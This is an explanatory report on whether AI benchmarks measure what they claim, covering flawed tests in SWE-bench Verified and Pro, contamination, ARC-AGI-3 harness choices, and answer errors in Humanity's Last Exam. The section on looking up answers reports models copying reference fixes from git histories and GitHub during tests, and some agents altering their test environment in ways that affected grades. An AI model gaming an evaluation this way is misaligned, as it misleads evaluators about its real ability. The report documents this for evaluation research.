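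OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept the 500 that had no major faults. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part.

Verified scores became standard in launch posts. The benchmark was attractive because its problems were real, no human had to grade the answers, and 500 tasks are much cheaper to run than 2,294. Some tasks did not run reliably on the testers' computers, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI calculates that its 16 missing tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably far less. That is usually harmless, but by early 2026 the leading models' scores were close enough for a point or two to matter.

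### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI dropped its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these independently, and another team rechecked any problem that a reviewer flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

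- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of the original fix that the problem description doesn't mention, so they rejected other fixes that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the description doesn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests that can reject a correct solution. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a program that draws diagrams of how the code is organised. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to include type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this happened to write a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model could make the diagrams display type hints correctly and still fail, because the tests crash on the missing name before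 they check any diagrams.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 are too wide because they cover bugs that its description doesn't mention. SymPy is a mathematics library, and one of its functions finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the description, the function misses a solution when a is divisible by p. For example, when n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17, the function didn't return the solution x = 0, even though 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others in the same function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug but fail the tests for the other two.

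The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The other 362 are probably fairer on average, because o3 kept passing them, which means their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find. But auditing problems that a model fails is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes separate research on lenient tests, in which researchers write plausible but wrong fixes and check whether the tests reject them.

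Even 16% is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed. Epoch had reasoned that maintainers approved every original fix and three reviewers then vetted every task. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The 2024 reviewers probably missed so much because they had to imagine what other valid solutions might look like. By 2026, models had produced thousands of actual solutions, and the engineers could examine where those failed.

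### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. The SWE-bench projects are public and popular, so their code, release notes and discussions are likely to be in any large set of training data. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

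To look for this more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the correct fix in front of it and 15 turns in which to draw out what the other model knew. A judge model then rated how much specific information came back, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models turned out to know some of the problems:

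- GPT-5.2, given part of an issue about a missing username, produced the exact fix. The real fix also dealt with a missing password, which the issue's title does not mention, and GPT-5.2 included that too.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

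These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but they do not show how much this inflated the scores. OpenAI published a handful of transcripts without saying how many of the 500 fixes each model could recall. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out anyway. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but its post does not say how much more likely.

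Jimenez and colleagues had considered the danger in 2023. They compared results on issues from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, when given the right files, solved 4.87% of the earlier issues and 4.23% of the later ones. They also noted that their method could keep supplying new issues, so researchers could always test a model on problems more recent than its training data. Developers instead settled on a fixed list of 500 issues, all public by August 2024.

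### The reply from SWE-bench's authors

Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, replied to OpenAI's post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Press agreed that Verified was saturated, with an Anthropic model scoring 93.9%, but argued that it was still useful for developers who had not reached that level. Press added that every benchmark saturates eventually and that two other versions, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal, were not yet saturated. The team had also moved on to new kinds of tests, such as CodeClash, in which models compete against each other.

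Another user objected that this missed the point, since OpenAI had complained about wrong tests and memorised answers, and a benchmark can have both problems long before it saturates. The objection is good, and the 93.9% score strengthens it. A model with that score fails about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found flawed. Some of those passes may have been lucky or well-informed guesses about what the tests required, and the engineers may have judged some problems too harshly. But the closer the problems were to impossible, the more of those passes must have come from memory.

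But OpenAI went too far when it wrote that gains on Verified no longer reflect real improvement. A third user pointed out that a model that scores 90% is certainly better than one that scores 40%, though nobody can tell whether 93% is better than 90%. Comparisons across large gaps are still useful for small or open-weight models, and researchers continue to make them. In October 2026, *TestJack* (2026) still described Verified as the de facto standard for testing coding agents.

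### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and the solutions often span several files. Grading works as in SWE-bench, but people have supplemented each issue with a list of requirements and a description of the interface, which should prevent surprises like `get_annotation`. The projects have copyleft licences, which may make developers more reluctant to train on their code. In February, OpenAI found some cases of contamination in Pro, but no model could recite a complete fix.

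OpenAI retracted the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had screened all 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The faults included those found earlier, as well as tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass and descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

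The agents' 27% and the engineers' 34% are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. By OpenAI's own figures, the share of known bad tasks was about twice as high in the replacement as in the benchmark it replaced, though tasks were selected differently for the two audits.

Other audits have reached quite different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reported that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, while Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. Most of the gap comes from what each auditor counted. The LessWrong author counted only tasks that a capable model can't solve, while OpenAI also included tasks that are too easy to pass. The 480 include 223 tasks for which the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Without those, the figure is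 257 tasks, or 35%, close to the 34% from OpenAI's engineers. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that about a third of the tasks have a fault in the description or the tests.

The faults are often small. In one task, which is to return an app's name, two of the four agent set-ups that Dan and colleagues tried followed the instructions and returned "Sample.app". The test accepts only "Sample", because the original programmer's code removed the ending, a step missing from the instructions. In another task, the model has to build a cache, which stores recent results so that they don't have to be looked up again. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

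AI agents now do much of this auditing, but they also make mistakes. The engineers who worked on V2 rejected many of the agents' complaints, most often the claim that a task's instructions gave away the solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a test in which counting every flagged task as a success overstated AI auditors' detection rate by up to 54 percentage points, presumably because an auditor often flags a faulty task for the wrong reason. OpenAI and Scale AI had people check the flags, which makes their totals more credible than a purely automated count.

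### Looking up the answer

A model can find a fix during the test even if it hasn't memorised it. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, keeps a project's full history, and some copies of the projects in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro included later changes, including the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from these histories.

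An agent with internet access can also copy solutions from GitHub. While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of the 351. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on a benchmark of 731 tasks, far more than the usual gap between rival models. The model could apparently solve about two thirds of the copied tasks on its own, so copying a solution doesn't prove that it lacked the ability.

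Testers have responded by restricting what agents can access. When Epoch AI runs Verified, it removes all project history after the date of the issue and blocks network access. In V2, an agent can connect only to the model, and the grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project, because some agents had altered other software in their test environment in ways that affected the grade. These measures don't stop a model from using fixes it learned in training.

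V2 came out in October 2026 with 642 tasks. To test a rewritten instruction, the team gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, and kept the new version only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four tasks (99.4%), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%, Kimi K3 at 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 96.9%. Flaws in the benchmark probably caused most of the failures that strong models still had on the original version, although some of the repairs also made tasks easier by stating what the tests require.

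Frontier models had thus already saturated V2 on the day it was published. V2 also has a Hard split of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 98.0% for Opus 5 to 52.9% for the small Claude Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.1 scores 92.2% on this split and GPT-6 Astra scores 90.2%, a difference of one task. Those two models also ran in different harnesses, and the choice of harness can change scores on SWE-bench Pro.

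One alternative to reusing old pull requests is to write new tasks. For DeepSWE, a 113-task benchmark from the company Datacurve, people wrote new problems and tests for real projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an overview from June 2026, reported that the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, even though the instructions are shorter. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 12 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, which it has since replaced too.

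### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench, which includes the spectrum analysis task described earlier, has always had contributors write each task together with its tests, rather than relying on GitHub issues. The tasks cover science, security and model training as well as software. Writing tasks and tests together avoids the mismatch between an old issue and somebody else's tests, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited version 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%), about the same proportion as in SWE-bench Pro.

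They also measured how the defects affected the results, which OpenAI's audits did not. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). Faulty tasks can therefore distort scores badly while leaving a ranking mostly intact. This should reassure a customer choosing between models more than a developer that uses an absolute score to decide whether a model is safe to release. The order at the top of a leaderboard may still be unreliable, because two models there may be a single point apart.

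The Terminal-Bench team now treats the benchmark as software that needs constant maintenance. For version 4.0, it fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every recent model solved every time, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions and two with other faults. It also gave agents eight hours for every task, after finding that time limits had caused some of the failures. When the first part of the version number changes, testers must run the models again, while a change in the second part only requires them to regrade the old runs. Version 4.1 is already out, with the same 66 tasks and updated tests.

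Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* showed three models with similar scores at the top in late November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Each model made 198 attempts, so Kimi succeeded on four more than Carbon, and Carbon on two more than Astra. The order could easily change if Artificial Analysis ran the test again.

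Version 4.0 still has weaknesses. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or cases where a model exceeds its output limit, so a low score may partly reflect a developer's safety filters or the tester's settings. The tasks are public, and solutions to more of them will probably leak, as two already have. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers also help pay for the leaderboard runs.

### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

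All the benchmarks described so far test whether code works. Real projects require more than that, and METR has found that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass SWE-bench. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition (2026) present a benchmark designed to test whether a maintainer would accept a change. The first version, released in June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

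Each criterion is either a blocker, a fault for which the maintainer would refuse to merge the change, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check that the change works. For some complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names that the agent chose, so a solution would not fail merely for lacking a function called `get_annotation`.
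- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original, broken code. If they pass there, they can't be detecting the bug.
- A scope check looks for edits to files or lines that the task gave no reason to touch.
- A language model reviews the readability and design of the code.

One task shows how strict the grading can be. It asks for a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but, for warnings several lines long, used it only for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text, but the change failed a blocker because if somebody later altered the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a long warning would go there.

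This looks a little like the narrow tests that OpenAI objected to in Verified, since the code works and the instructions don't mention long warnings. But a good programmer could infer this requirement from the function's purpose, whereas nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`. Some criteria will still depend on one maintainer's taste.

At first, the best score on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, was only 13.4%, from Opus 4.8, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks. By October, a slightly revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, no longer separated the best models well, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of 132 tasks. The average solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than before. The scores below are Cognition's own, from 27 October, with each model at its best reasoning effort.

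| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Kimi K3 had scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro V2, so the choice of coding benchmark can change which of two models ranks higher. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its launch table.

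Part of the extra difficulty comes from what Cognition calls thoroughness. The instructions might report a bug in one place when neighbouring code has the same bug, and the agent is expected to find and fix both. Cognition contrasts this with Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a typical task spells out everything. In one example, the agent must write a faster version of a graph library, and the instructions list which features to include, which to leave out and the required 5,000-fold speed-up. Detailed instructions make the grading fairer, and Terminal-Bench is probably the better test of raw problem-solving. FrontierCode is closer to how people give work to a colleague, but it leaves more room for disagreement about what the agent should have inferred.

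Cognition says that FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, but its post is inconsistent about whether this figure covers only false positives (wrong solutions that pass) or all grading errors. Some changes that maintainers accepted might also fail the benchmark. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution is not the one the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the merged code.

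Two sets of FrontierCode 2.0 results are in circulation, one from Artificial Analysis and one from Cognition. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness for every model, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. Models on Cognition's leaderboard run in different harnesses, including their developers' own and Cognition's Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Both companies give zero to an agent that looks up the solution online.

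Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination. This should prevent models from reproducing memorized fixes, as they did with Verified, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Independent engineers could check SWE-bench Pro's tests line by line only because Scale AI had published them. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

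## What do tests of general intelligence such as ARC-AGI measure?

Developers train their models heavily on code, so a high score on a coding benchmark may reflect practice as much as general ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly that engineers can produce almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to play draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

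A test based on this definition needs tasks that nobody can practise for and that require very little learned knowledge. It also helps if people find the tasks easy, because if an untrained person solves a puzzle in half a minute and a frontier model can't solve it at all, the model probably lacks some general ability that the person has. Chollet designed puzzles of this kind and in 2024 co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and holds a yearly contest. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

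### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid is three cells by three, with some cells coloured and the rest black, and the second is nine by nine. The solver replaces each coloured cell with a copy of the whole small grid, and each black cell with a black block. The task contains no words, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

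ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps or depend on one another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper for the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. In the game tu93, which resembles a maze, the player has to work out how to move and how to deal with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

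The designers banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

### Counting moves against people

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is h and a model needs a actions, then:

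level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps the score for a level at 115% to stop one lucky shortcut from distorting the average. (The printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%.) Official runs stop at five times the baseline, so a model gets at least 4% for completing a level and nothing otherwise.

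Later levels count for more of a game's score. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A model that finished every level with a fifth more actions than the baseline would score 69%, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model won 70% of the games. In practice, unfinished levels probably account for most of the lost points, since ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

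The "human level" baseline is also higher than a typical person's performance because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI was explaining its own poor score, but the pattern is similar for ARC-AGI-1. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers who averaged 64% on a public set of tasks, although 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively, but a typical person would fail many of them.

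Counting actions is also only one way to measure efficiency. ARC Prize chose it because actions can be counted the same way for people and machines, and because it penalises blind trial and error. Comparing costs gives a very different result. A run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished.

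### The scores since 2025

Scores on both newer versions began close to zero. Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table continues with ARC Prize's later results. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores all come from the standard harness, the plain setup ARC Prize uses for every developer. The November figures for that harness come from *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both Mowshowitz, 2026). For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the ARC-AGI-2 score is the one listed for the whole model family.

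| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |

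ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models, because nine of the models or families on ARC Prize's list from September to November are tied at 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 is close to that point. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are still nine points apart on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so a gap of a point or two would mean little, but nine points is probably a real difference under those conditions.

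### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. That setup originated in a complaint OpenAI made in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. OpenAI's researchers found from the game logs that the model kept forgetting what it had worked out.

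Frontier models generate private reasoning before they reply. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, leaving the model with only its past moves and the short notes it had written. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. It kept the private reasoning between actions and used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history, instead of dropping the oldest moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

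According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach to keep comparisons fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it with both the standard approach and a second setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter harness. This harness makes the same two changes but gives the model no advice on how to play.

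| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points, which suggests that compaction accounted for much of the gain. Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall.

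ARC Prize now publishes both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every model the same interface and leaves it to choose what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies because it is the same for all of them, although it puts a model that normally relies on its hidden reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that writes good notes.

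The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 79% to 70.3% on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 leads on ARC Prize's results page with 100%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize promises clear labels in its testing policy, but the page doesn't identify the harness. These must be each model's best results, since Fable's score is well above 79%. So models from three companies have saturated the benchmark when using their own memory features.

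Astra was clearly much better at these games than its predecessor, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from its predecessor's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same two settings, reached only 38.3%, though on the public games instead of the private ones. Some press reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two setups and exaggerates the gain.

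### What does a high score show?

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a step change in frontier capabilities but said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI. ARC Prize's main evidence for real learning comes from the recorded games. In the game s5i5, the player clicks controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts. Astra worked out which control did what, noted the length of each part in a shorthand it had invented, and planned a sequence of changes. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

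ARC Prize is cautious because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of the real world. Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, was also cautious in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the result impressive and welcomed the model's use of explicit symbolic rules, but thought nobody yet knew how robust this ability was. OpenAI had used the 99.9% score to declare the start of the AGI era. The benchmark can't support that claim, since a model could master these games and still be poor at work that takes weeks or has no clear goal.

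The text format explains little of ARC-AGI-3's low early scores. Models receive each grid as text, while people see a picture, so one objection was that a model might fail because it can't make out the shapes. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% in the same format with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. The model could evidently read the grid well enough once it had a good strategy. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness, so the harness had not given it a general ability to learn games. OpenAI's experiment also kept the text format and nearly tripled the score.

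The suspicion that developers train for the test has some support, at least for the older versions. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles contained only numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* said more bluntly that laboratories were tuning their systems to the benchmark's logic.

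Specialised systems can score highly on ARC-AGI puzzles through preparation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, that were competitive on these puzzles. In the yearly contest, teams run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from 24% to 91.25% in a year, and that the best team on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

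*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using an open-weight model on a single graphics card. Its designers instructed the model to test its guesses with short bursts of moves and to keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Frieder credits the result to many separate design choices. Much of the system's intelligence may therefore come from its designers. For comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an ordinary model without such preparation, had 3.26% on ARC Prize's own list in September.

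None of this proves that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trained on imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private, deliberately made them different from the public ones, and requires developers to delete the test data after a run. But outsiders can't see what else is in the training data. ARC Prize also looks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games (the private games it uses to test commercial models). That check depends on knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize's launch paper describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper's description.

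ARC-AGI-2 scores are a poor guide to ARC-AGI-3 scores, which also suggests that scores on the older test had come to depend partly on practice. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, about two points below Claude Sonnet 5.5. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists Sonnet at 72.44% and Inkling at 2.55%. Different harnesses may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

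Critics object that no system could ever pass, because ARC Prize releases a harder test each time models catch up. ARC Prize openly describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, which is bound to change as models improve. The dates mostly support its defence that it wasn't simply reacting to models' success. It held a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in July and August 2025, when frontier models were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-2. It also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

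Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019, but some of the foundation's predictions have failed. It expected that even when models solved a game, they would need far more actions than people, and in September it acknowledged that it was wrong. Its launch paper also claimed that AI could reason well only where it had plenty of relevant knowledge, and that highly efficient adaptation was well out of reach. If Astra had no special preparation for the games, its scores less than six months after the launch are strong evidence against both claims.

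The critics have a point about how to interpret the scores models get when a new version of ARC-AGI launches. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so these scores will nearly always be very low. They are evidence of a weakness, but they don't show how many other weaknesses remain or how long this one will last. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, where it would be much harder to compare AI results with an untrained person's performance.

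### Humanity's Last Exam

Unlike ARC-AGI, which relies as little as possible on learned knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge that only specialists have. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released it in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers and academics, supplied questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to ancient languages, and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The final version has 2,500 questions, each with one short or multiple-choice answer.

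To keep the exam difficult, the organisers tested every proposed question on several frontier models and rejected those the models could answer. Human experts then reviewed the rest. The leading models scored below 10% at first. As with a new version of ARC-AGI, the low scores were partly due to how the organisers selected the questions.

The selection could also let through questions for which the contributor's answer was wrong, because a model that gave the right answer would appear to fail, making the question look difficult. Human reviewers had to catch such mistakes, but the instructions didn't require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

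FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the expected answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a second, and theory predicts that it would be a solid at room temperature. The exam's organisers commissioned their own review of these subjects and put the share of faulty questions at about 18%. Even at the lower figure, a perfectly knowledgeable model would score only about 82% in those subjects, unless it guessed or had memorised the wrong answers.

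That ceiling mattered little when models scored below 10%, but it matters now that Claude Fable 5.1 has reached 65.0% with tools, as of September 2026. The chemistry and biology audits can't establish the error rate in other subjects. If it is similar, bad questions could account for more than half of the remaining 35 points.

HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of HLE, is meant to give a more accurate measurement. Better answer keys should raise the highest achievable score, although its scores aren't comparable with those on the full exam. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, behind Fable 5.2. The two models are in the same order on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. Rankings on HLE and ARC-AGI-3 don't always match so well. In September, GPT-6 Astra had by far the best standard ARC-AGI-3 score, but it was almost eight points behind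 Fable 5.1 on the full HLE with tools.

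## What does METR's time horizon say about a model?

METR's time horizon is a length of human working time, so it is easier to picture than a percentage on ARC-AGI or Humanity's Last Exam, which has no obvious meaning outside the test. METR usually reports the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed half the time.

METR's chart of these horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the power of computer chips. The paper adds that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

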